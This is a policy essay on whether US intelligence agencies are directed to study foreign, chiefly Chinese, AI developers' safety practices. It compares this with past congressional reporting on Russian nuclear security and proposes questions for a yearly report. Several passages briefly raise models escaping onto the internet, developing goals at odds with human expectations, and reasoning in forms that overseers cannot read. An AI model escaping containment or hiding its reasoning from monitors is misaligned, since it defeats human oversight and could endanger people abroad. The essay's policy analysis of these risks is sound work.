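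The Action Plan gives one possible reason for looking mainly at domestic models. It says that because the United States leads in AI, the risks in American models "are likely to be a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess". Testing an American model is certainly cheaper than recruiting a spy, and the reasoning is sound for capabilities, since a Chinese model will probably be able to find serious software flaws within a year or so of an American one. But it doesn't extend to precautions, because testing an American model can't show whether a Chinese developer will run the same test before releasing its own model's weights.

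### The case for a broader reading

One could argue from the Action Plan's wording that the directives already cover safety. The words "that may have national security implications" describe projects, not individual facts. Once the Chengdu project qualifies, as any frontier project would, intelligence on it could include its staff, its electricity supply and its emergency plan. On this reading, all seven facts are covered, including the four marked "arguable" in that column.

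The lawyer could make a similar argument about NSPM-11, since "governance" can include a company's internal rules and a frontier laboratory that cannot halt a dangerous run is a threat to its neighbours. Trump's opening complaint about rivals' poor oversight of military AI also suggests that he sees carelessness abroad as part of the problem. Even NSM-25 offers some help, because Section 5 made it US policy that diplomacy on AI should support "improvements to the safety, security, and trustworthiness of AI systems worldwide", and judging whether safety is improving in China requires knowing its current state.

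Presidents write such orders broadly on purpose. A memorandum that tells agencies to watch a foreign missile programme needn't mention fuel pumps, because specialists will add them later in a collection requirement. An order about foreign AI might omit the word "safety" simply for the same reason.

Most of this is right about what the directives permit. The argument from section 5 is the weakest part, because Biden gave the international work to diplomats and no intelligence agency had to supply them with facts. The other points show that an officer who asked about the Chengdu company's emergency plan could cite a current White House document to justify the question.

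The comparison with fuel pumps is less convincing. Any engineer assigned to a missile programme will examine the pumps, because the missile can't fly without them, but an analyst can describe a model's abilities in full without asking who could have cancelled the model. A study of abilities doesn't automatically cover safety, so someone usually has to ask for it.

Officials and lawmakers can also ask explicitly about a rival's thinking when they want to know it. In its August 2026 report, the Senate Intelligence Committee called for more attention to China's "intentions" near the moon as well as its programmes. The report also directs the DNI to write about foreign scam centres, cover eight named groups and discuss "any intelligence collection gaps". The committee published both directions, so secrecy does not always prevent this kind of detail. There is no comparable public direction on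 foreign AI safety.

### Permission to ask and an order to ask

Permission lets an agency investigate a question and cite the text if anyone objects, but only an order obliges it to investigate. An order mostly affects how much effort the agency makes, rather than what it may legally do. The CIA did not need NSPM-11's permission to recruit an engineer in Chengdu, because its power to collect foreign intelligence comes from much older laws and orders. Presidents use memoranda like this one to change agencies' priorities.

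In a busy office, a topic marked "arguable" will often fare no better than one marked "not covered". Suppose two analysts want the same Mandarin translator for a week, one for the Chengdu company's contract for next year's chips and the other for its internal manual on dangerous capabilities. Both have permission, but the first will usually get the translator because NSPM-11 explicitly lists "chips, servers, accelerators". The second has to persuade a manager that the manual counts as governance, that it poses a threat, and that the threat is worth a week of the translator's time.

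Permission still has some value. If a worried engineer brings the manual to an American consulate, an officer who can connect it to a recognised subject is more likely to report it than to file it away. Agencies may learn much of what they know about foreign safety practice this way, as a by-product of other work.

Even a "plain" mark does not mean that a directive orders anyone to find a particular fact. The Action Plan's marks are all permissions, because the plan is advice. NSM-25 did contain an order, but only to review priorities, and that order is no longer in force. Section 1535 orders an assessment. In NSPM-11, Trump ordered the DNI to give priority to broad categories that include the Chengdu cluster, the military contract and the security of the company's servers. The DNI could comply by studying other companies, without ever learning the cluster's size. Orders to find a particular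 fact exist only in collection requirements, which are secret.

The practical difference between capability and posture is therefore one of degree. Agencies have a standing order to prioritize a subject that plainly includes the cluster, and officials who want to know its size are easy to find. Whether the same order covers the emergency plan is disputed, and there is no public sign that any official wants to know about it.

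### How secret documents could overturn these results

A single line in the classified annex to NSPM-11, if the White House has issued that annex, could change most of the "arguable" marks. The annex might state that "governance" includes developers' rules for testing and halting models, or it might simply list the questions.

The National Intelligence Priorities Framework (NIPF) could have the same effect. If it includes AI accidents abroad as a topic and ranks China high on it, agencies may already be looking for breakouts and emergency plans. Secret documents could also narrow the coverage. An annex that told agencies to concentrate on the Chinese army would give the Chengdu company's release tests even lower priority than the public text does. A low rank in the NIPF could make a "plain" mark nearly worthless.

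Some of these facts are more likely than others to be on a secret list. The breakout is probably the most likely, because a model loose on the internet could reach American networks and because Clayton's task force has been dealing with incidents at American companies. Pre-release tests for biological weapons risks come next, since officials have worried about AI and pathogens for years. The authority to halt a run seems the least likely, because it concerns an event that may never happen and the answer might be unwritten and known only to a few managers.

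### What published evidence would show it

A declassified annex or list of NIPF topics would settle the question, but outsiders may wait years for one, as they did for Bush's cybersecurity directive.

An official warning could come much sooner. The NSA and its partners issued an advisory on copying in September. If they issued another about a breakout that the Chengdu company had never disclosed, someone had probably either been looking for such incidents or found this one by luck. Two or three such advisories would rule out luck and indicate that someone was looking.

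The next Annual Threat Assessment could provide weaker evidence. A sentence such as "Chinese developers probably lack reliable means of halting a training run" would suggest that analysts had weighed sources on the point, because "probably" has a defined meaning in their reports. A mention that China had published new safety rules would suggest only that analysts had read the rules.

The Pentagon's report under section 1535 could also help, since it must cover all the committee's duties, including the one on adversaries, according to AGORA's copy of the law. If the public part discusses whether Chinese developers or commanders could stop their own systems, the committee must have thought the question belonged in its forecast. Readers would still need to check the report's sources, because the committee's staff could have taken the facts from Chinese companies' publications.

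Speeches and model tests would be easy to overrate as evidence that US agencies are collecting intelligence on foreign AI developers. Officials can give speeches about reckless foreign laboratories without intelligence to support them, as the opening of NSPM-11 shows. A CAISI report on a Chinese model's refusals would show that someone had tested the model, but not that any agency was studying its developer.

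A senator could also ask Clayton in an open hearing whether any current collection requirement covers how foreign developers prevent AI accidents. He might decline to answer in public, which would reveal nothing. A plain "no" would be the best evidence yet that the secret texts omit this subject, as the public ones do.

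## Should agencies be told to watch foreign safety practice?

Congress has asked for this kind of intelligence before. From 1998 to 2013, the law required the head of US intelligence to report every year on how safely Russia kept its nuclear weapons, materials and power stations. No public directive requires similar reporting on foreign AI, and no analyst seems to have set out in detail what such a directive should contain. The reports on Russia suggest that a modest requirement would be worth having, although Chinese AI laboratories would be much harder to study than Russian nuclear sites were.

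### What Congress asked about Russia

In the 1990s, many American officials worried that Russia would lose control of the nuclear arsenal it had inherited from the Soviet Union. Press reports and remarks by Russian officials about possible missing warheads added to the concern, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). In October 1998, Congress began requiring a yearly report. The requirement appears in the U.S. Code's *Additional annual reports from the Director of National Intelligence*. The report went to the congressional intelligence committees and the party leaders in both chambers. It had to be unclassified but could include a classified annex.

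The law listed four subjects. The findings in the table come from the tenth report, ODNI's *Safety and Security of Russian Nuclear Facilities and Military Forces* (2011).

| Subject in the law | ODNI's finding in 2011 | Nearest question about a Chinese AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Russia's ability to maintain its nuclear forces | Slow but steady modernisation, despite rising costs | Does it have the money and staff to keep its safeguards working? |
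| Security at civilian and military nuclear sites | Better than before, but vulnerable to a determined insider | How well does it guard its model weights? |
| Reliability of controls and safety systems at civilian sites | Better with Western help, but older reactors would never meet Western standards | Does it test for catastrophic dangers, and do its safeguards work? |
| Reliability of command and control of the nuclear forces | Unauthorised launch "highly unlikely" while existing safeguards last | Who can halt a training run or withdraw a model? |

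Congress wanted to know how careful the Russians were, and none of the four subjects depends on Russia wishing Americans harm. The public texts on AI include no question about how careful Chinese developers are.

The questions stayed the same for years, so a senator could compare one report with the next. The National Intelligence Council's *Annual Report to Congress* of February 2002 was the third in the series. Bleek reports in *Report Evaluates Russian Nuclear Weapons Security* that the council judged Russia's control of its weapons "adequate" but found that falling military budgets had strained it. The council called accidental or unauthorised use "highly unlikely". The Director of National Intelligence's *Safety and Security of Russian Nuclear Facilities and Military Forces* (2006) covered the same four subjects. In 2011 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence repeated the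 "highly unlikely" judgement, but warned that its concern would rise if central political authority in Russia broke down.

Arms Control Wonk's *Safety and Security of Russian Nuclear Facilities* noted that the 2004 edition repeated a judgement from 2002, which acknowledged that smugglers had taken nuclear material undetected and that US intelligence didn't know how much. Seven years later, ODNI still didn't know. It could cite only known cases, such as that of a Russian citizen caught in Georgia in 2006 trying to sell about 100 grams of highly enriched uranium. It was also unsure whether Russia would maintain the security equipment that the United States had paid for.

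### Why Congress stopped asking

Congress repealed the duty on 14 January 2013 in the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2013* (2013). Six months earlier, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence said in its report on the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2013* (2012) that the DNI wanted fewer recurring reports because they took up much of the agencies' time. The committee proposed dropping eight that were burdensome and whose contents Congress could get in other ways or no longer needed. Its explanation did not name the eight, and the final act dropped only four, but the Russian report was probably dropped for one of these reasons.

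Russia annexed Crimea fourteen months after the repeal, which showed that Congress was wrong if it had thought the subject was out of date. In February 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that little was known about current conditions at Russian nuclear sites. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020) credited past American involvement with improving security there. The end of that involvement probably reduced what Americans knew more than the repeal did. Still, a yearly report would have shown Congress how much less its analysts knew.

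### Where the comparison breaks down

American access made the Russian reports possible. General Eugene Habiger, a former commander of US nuclear forces, visited several Russian storage sites in October 1997 and June 1998 and left with no major concerns about their security, according to the Congressional Research Service. The United States then paid for fences, sensors and accounting systems, and its contractors could see many of the sites they were improving. Russia refused to let Americans into the plants that temporarily stored some warheads after assembly or before dismantling, so the United States could not help secure those plants. Americans are likewise shut out of almost every part of a Chinese AI laboratory.

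Analysts studying reactors also had agreed standards to apply. ODNI could state that Russia's older reactors lacked a Western-style containment structure, the shell that holds in radiation after a serious accident. AI has no such standard, and American developers disagree about what testing is adequate, so two competent analysts could read the same Chinese test report and reach different conclusions.

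Two Russian organisations, the defence ministry and the state nuclear corporation Rosatom, ran nearly all the nuclear activity of interest. Chinese frontier AI is spread across several competing companies, each with its own practices, and it changes faster. A Chinese developer may replace its best model twice in a year, whereas in 2011 Russia planned to keep its eleven Chernobyl-type reactors running for years, until some time before 2030.

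Finally, Congress could act directly on the Russian findings, for example by paying for a better fence at a poorly protected storage site. The United States has no programme to repair the safeguards of Chinese AI companies, and Beijing would be unlikely to accept one. A report on Chinese AI would need other uses, and its supporters can offer three: better decisions about how fast to develop AI, earlier warning of accidents, and preparation for an agreement.

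### Decisions about how fast to go

Americans already base their choices about the pace of AI on beliefs about China. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter calling for the ability to slow development, with the necessary tools built through international coordination. The letter had 1,224 signatures, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Fortune (2026) contrasted this request with the long-held belief that a pause would give China an advantage, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported the same fear among laboratories and policymakers.

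In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued in September for improving models more slowly. He also thought that not building AI at all would either deprive people of its benefits or leave the technology "in the hands of authoritarian powers". As part of the same plan, he asked Washington to stop selling powerful chips to China and to crack down on smuggling, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

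These proposals assume that Chinese developers will keep advancing unless an agreement or a shortage of chips holds them back. The public evidence for this assumption is thin, though it may be true. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't stop while China continues, but he finds Amodei's claim about the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* adds that constraints on the industry and Beijing's priorities have pushed Chinese developers towards other kinds of progress.

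Intelligence on safety practice would also help officials learn what Chinese developers do when they find a danger. Suppose American laboratories lead by six months and stop for three to fix a dangerous fault. If their Chinese rivals never stop, the lead falls to three months. If the rivals would stop for two months on reaching the same point, the lead later recovers to five. An American official who knew that the rivals would stop would find the pause much easier to defend.

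The case for requiring agencies to watch foreign safety practice depends on three premises: a rival's caution affects how much the United States would lose by slowing down, agencies can learn something about that caution, and officials will act on what they learn. The last is the weakest. A prudent official might ignore evidence that a Chinese company is being cautious, because the company could abandon its caution as soon as it saw a chance to take the lead. On that view, Washington should track China's supply of chips and assume that its companies won't be cautious.

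This objection is persuasive when the evidence is a company's stated intentions, but less so when the company is constrained, for example by a regulator that has already blocked a release. Assuming the worst also pushes American developers to hurry, which makes accidents at home more likely. Collection would therefore be most useful if it focused on Chinese rules with a record of enforcement.

### Warning of an accident

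An accident in a Chinese laboratory could hurt Americans if a model spread to computers abroad or a thief stole a poorly guarded one. This is a reason to watch foreign safety practice only if the harm could cross borders, signs of trouble would appear beforehand, and Americans could do something useful with a warning.

Oliver Guest of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, welcomed the Action Plan's recommendation on foreign frontier AI because it could prevent surprises. He pointed out that DeepSeek's success seemed to surprise many policymakers, although some people had noticed the company months earlier using open sources. Guest was writing about capabilities, but much of his reasoning also applies to safety practice. If officials could miss a company that outsiders were already discussing, they could easily miss a weakness that the company had reason to hide.

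CNAS (2026) argued in June for judging Chinese systems by what they can do as well as by how far behind they are. A model that trails the American frontier by six months can still be dangerous. CNAS wanted the Commerce Department to publish a national security risk assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release.

That proposal also suggests the main objection, which is that fast tests of released models may give more useful warning than a study of safety practices at laboratories. A hospital needs to patch the same software flaw whether a Chinese model exploits it by accident or under orders, and a yearly report on safety practice would not predict when an accident would happen.

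Both points are right about released models. But outsiders cannot test a model that a laboratory is still training or keeps for its own use, and some of the worst accidents could involve such models. If the NSA knew which laboratories had weak containment, it would know where to watch for odd network traffic. The warning argument therefore supports a short list of the riskiest laboratories better than a broad survey.

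### A baseline for agreements

President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026. The next day he told reporters that they "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails" for AI, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that both sides wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. China's own account of the meeting gave few details. If talks follow, American negotiators will need to know what Chinese developers already do. Otherwise, they may make a concession to get a practice that is already routine in China.

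In 2025, Guest and his IAPS colleague Joe O'Brien suggested that, as one possible guardrail, the two countries could agree not to let models reason in a form that nobody can read. Many models reason step by step in ordinary language before they answer, and people can read this reasoning for signs of trouble. Developers might find unreadable reasoning more efficient. A negotiator would want to know whether Chinese companies monitor their models' reasoning now and whether any plan to stop using readable reasoning. Outsiders can check an open-weight model for readable reasoning, but not the models that companies keep private.

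Writers on verification expect intelligence agencies to help enforce any such deal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a draft treaty, with notes that envisage national intelligence work supplementing the treaty body's own monitoring. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which is about chips that would enforce agreed limits, cites as a precedent that intelligence agencies have found undeclared military nuclear sites, which international inspectors then investigated. Its example, a site in Syria, only partly fits because Israel bombed it in 2007 before any inspector arrived.

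Most of this literature is about detecting secret projects and measuring their capabilities. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) covers hacking and human sources as ways to learn how capable a secret AI project is. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists inspections of developers' safety and security practices, but separately from espionage. Even people who want an agreement seem to have thought more about detecting violations than about learning how the other side works before talks begin.

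One objection is that governments could establish the baseline together, through declarations and inspections, once they agreed to talk. Spying on safety teams in the meantime might spoil the talks. If a Chinese laboratory discovered that an American agency had recruited one of its safety engineers, it might stop sending the others to conferences or letting them write things down. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* quotes analysts who fear that the rivalry could drive humanity "off a cliff".

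That is a good reason to start with published material and to approve riskier methods sparingly. It doesn't remove the need for a baseline, because someone must judge whether a declaration is true. Of the three arguments, recent events have strengthened this one most, since it was largely hypothetical until the two presidents discussed guardrails.

### Collectors are scarce

The first practical objection to a new requirement is staffing. When the Action Plan came out, Jenny Marron of IAPS warned that agencies facing budget and staff cuts would have to make trade-offs to carry it out. Since then ODNI has lost senior analysts, and former officials have told Congress that the agencies are falling behind in countering Chinese technology theft, as DiMolfetta reported. Engineers inside Chinese laboratories are also rare sources, and an officer who has an hour with one will want to ask about the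 next model rather than safety practice.

Capabilities are also more urgent in one sense. If a Chinese model can break into American banks this month, the government needs to know that before it learns about the developer's internal rules.

But the effort required depends a lot on how agencies collect the information. Recruiting a new source only to learn about emergency plans would take a lot of effort. Putting two more questions to an existing source, or searching reports already on file for information about safety tests, would take much less. A requirement that began with such a search would divert little from work on capabilities. The objection is much stronger against a separate collection programme, which would compete for the same few officers and translators.

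### Much of it is published

A sceptic could also point out that Chinese experts discuss AI dangers openly. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traced the origins of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a counterpart to Western AI safety institutes, without secret sources. It found that Chinese interest in AI safety began with a small group of scientists in the late 2010s and grew through events such as the 2023 safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain.

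More recently, three days before Xi met Trump, the Communist Party's theoretical journal *Qiushi* warned more bluntly that AI could improve itself rapidly, develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, the researcher Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Others may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and the article did not call for slowing down. Meanwhile, Z.ai says it wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

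Even individual engineers sometimes publish frank remarks that an intelligence officer might spend months trying to get from a source. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) includes a translation of a September blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher. Liu wrote that if he slowed down or sabotaged a model's training, other companies would build equivalent models anyway, and that he felt he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race".

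Liu also broke off a sentence about communism because he feared the censors would reject the rest. Chinese writers leave out what they dare not publish, and companies have their own reasons to omit failed tests. The researchers who found published safety results for fewer than 4 per cent of Chinese models could not tell how many of the others had been tested privately.

Official statements can overstate or understate a threat. In the early 2000s, the Russian general in charge of nuclear storage sites announced that his forces had twice stopped terrorists from scouting the sites. In 2007 his successor said that the supposed terrorists had been picking mushrooms. ODNI reported both versions without choosing between them.

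So much material is public that a good report could draw mainly on experts' analysis of it and use secret sources to check the points that matter most. That analysis takes people who know Chinese and understand AI, and some of the best of them work outside government. Chang (2023) and a colleague, for example, managed the CIA's open-source collection of Chinese scientific material before moving to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

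### Practice is hard to see and quick to change

Satellite images can show a data centre, but not whether its operator decided to skip a test. According to the draft treaty's notes, states may struggle to detect secret work on superintelligence even with all their intelligence methods. Unwritten habits are even harder to detect. The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists how to gain visibility into AI projects as an open question, with suggestions so far including espionage and interviews.

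A finding can also go out of date quickly. A company might disband its safety team in a week, and a chief executive could overrule a written policy in one phone call. Some statements in a yearly report would be false by the time it reached Congress.

This is the most serious objection, and it can't be fully answered. The sensible response is to ask about things that leave traces or change slowly: how many people work on safety, whether they can block a release, whether they have ever done so, and what happened after an accident. Insiders may sometimes volunteer the rest. The draft treaty's notes suggest that people on secret, dangerous projects could become whistleblowers because they fear what they are building.

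Partial answers can also be useful if analysts label them as partial. Congress learned from the Russian reports that nobody knew how much nuclear material was missing, which was a reason to pay for better accounting. If US agencies cannot tell whether any Chinese developer has a plan for halting a dangerous training run, saying so would also be useful, because officials could stop assuming that someone knows.

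### Findings can be bent to fit a policy

Almost any finding about Chinese safety practice would help some faction in Washington argue its case. If Chinese laboratories are found to be careless, one faction will argue for racing ahead of them and another for an urgent agreement. Some would take evidence of careful practice to mean that a slowdown is safe, while others would call it propaganda. The DNI now also runs AI policy at the White House, so he would be supplying evidence for decisions he helps to make.

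Published findings would also attract politicians with a case to make. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner opened their November report on Chinese models with the line "The United States has seen this movie before". Readers who assume they already know the outcome will pay little attention to evidence that a Chinese company has improved its safeguards.

The danger is real, but agencies wouldn't avoid it by ignoring the subject. Officials already make claims about Chinese recklessness, and without a formal assessment nobody has to show the evidence for them. The Russian reports are encouraging because they recorded improvements as well as faults, at a time when some members of Congress would have preferred only one or the other. Congress could encourage the same balance by requiring analysts to report what has improved and what has worsened, state their confidence, and record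 any disagreement between agencies.

### Existing orders already allow it

The broad wording of NSPM-11 already allows agencies to study foreign safety practice, which is the last objection to telling them to do it. But nothing requires them to. Agencies could also study Russian reactors before 1998, and Congress still thought it necessary to ask them to.

Lawmakers still make explicit requests of this kind about other subjects. A U.S. House draft of the 2026 intelligence act included a study of how agencies collect and analyse intelligence on foreign atrocities, though agencies could have studied those without being asked, too.

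Together, the objections make a strong case against a large new collection programme but a weak one against a short yearly report. The benefit would probably be modest, because much of what officials most want to know may stay hidden. But the report would cost little, and talks with China would make it more valuable.

### What a workable requirement would specify

The wording would have to be narrow enough that an agency could tell whether it had complied. "Report on foreign AI safety" would fail this test, because an analyst could satisfy it by summarising Chinese regulations. A better version would ask these questions about each foreign developer whose best model is within, say, a year of the American frontier:

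1. Which catastrophic dangers does it test for, both before release and before using a model internally?
2. What did it do after the last bad result?
3. How well does it protect its model weights from thieves, and its other systems from its own models?
4. Who can halt a training run or withdraw a model, and has anyone done so?
5. What accidents or near misses has it had, and whom did it tell?
6. What does its government require of it, and does anyone enforce those rules?

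The one-year limit would keep the list short and would apply to a laboratory in Paris as well as one in Beijing. Most of the questions are about past conduct, which is easier to establish than intentions and harder to fake.

The DNI is the natural choice to lead this work through the National Intelligence Council. One of the council's senior officers oversaw the Russian reports, and the council can combine all the agencies' views. It would need to replace the China experts it lost in 2026. The Energy Department's laboratories and CAISI could check the technical judgements, and CAISI could test whether a company's released models behave as its safety claims imply. The State Department should help choose each year's priorities, since its diplomats would be among the main users.

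Before the first full report, Congress could order a review of what agencies already know. It did this for biological weapons in 2010, in a provision in the notes to the U.S. Code. The DNI had 180 days to describe the agencies' collection efforts, identify gaps and any shortage of staff with scientific or language skills, and write a plan for closing the most important gaps. He then had to start carrying out the plan within 30 days of submitting the report. A similar review for AI would show whether the full report was feasible before anyone spent much on it.

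The yearly report should be unclassified, with a classified annex for anything that might expose a source. The law would also have to require the report's publication, because the 1998 law required only that the report be unclassified. The 2002 edition appeared on the CIA's website, but the public copy of the 2011 edition came from a freedom-of-information release in April 2016.

The intelligence committees and party leaders received the Russian reports. For AI reports, Congress should add the committees that oversee foreign affairs and commerce as recipients, because they would have to consider any agreement or export rule based on the findings. The public part should also go to American developers, who could compare foreign practice with their own.

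A full report once a year is about right, if officials keep to that schedule. They produced only ten reports on Russia in the thirteen years after Congress began requiring them, and seventeen months passed between the editions of September 2000 and February 2002. A gap that long might have been tolerable for reactors, but it would be too long for AI.

Congress could separately require agencies to notify it of sudden changes. Its provisions on Iran's nuclear weapons programme require notice of a decision to "accelerate, decelerate, or cease" any significant element of the programme. A similar clause for AI might require notice within fifteen days if a leading foreign developer abandoned a safety test it used to run, lost control of a model, or stopped a training run because of what it had found.
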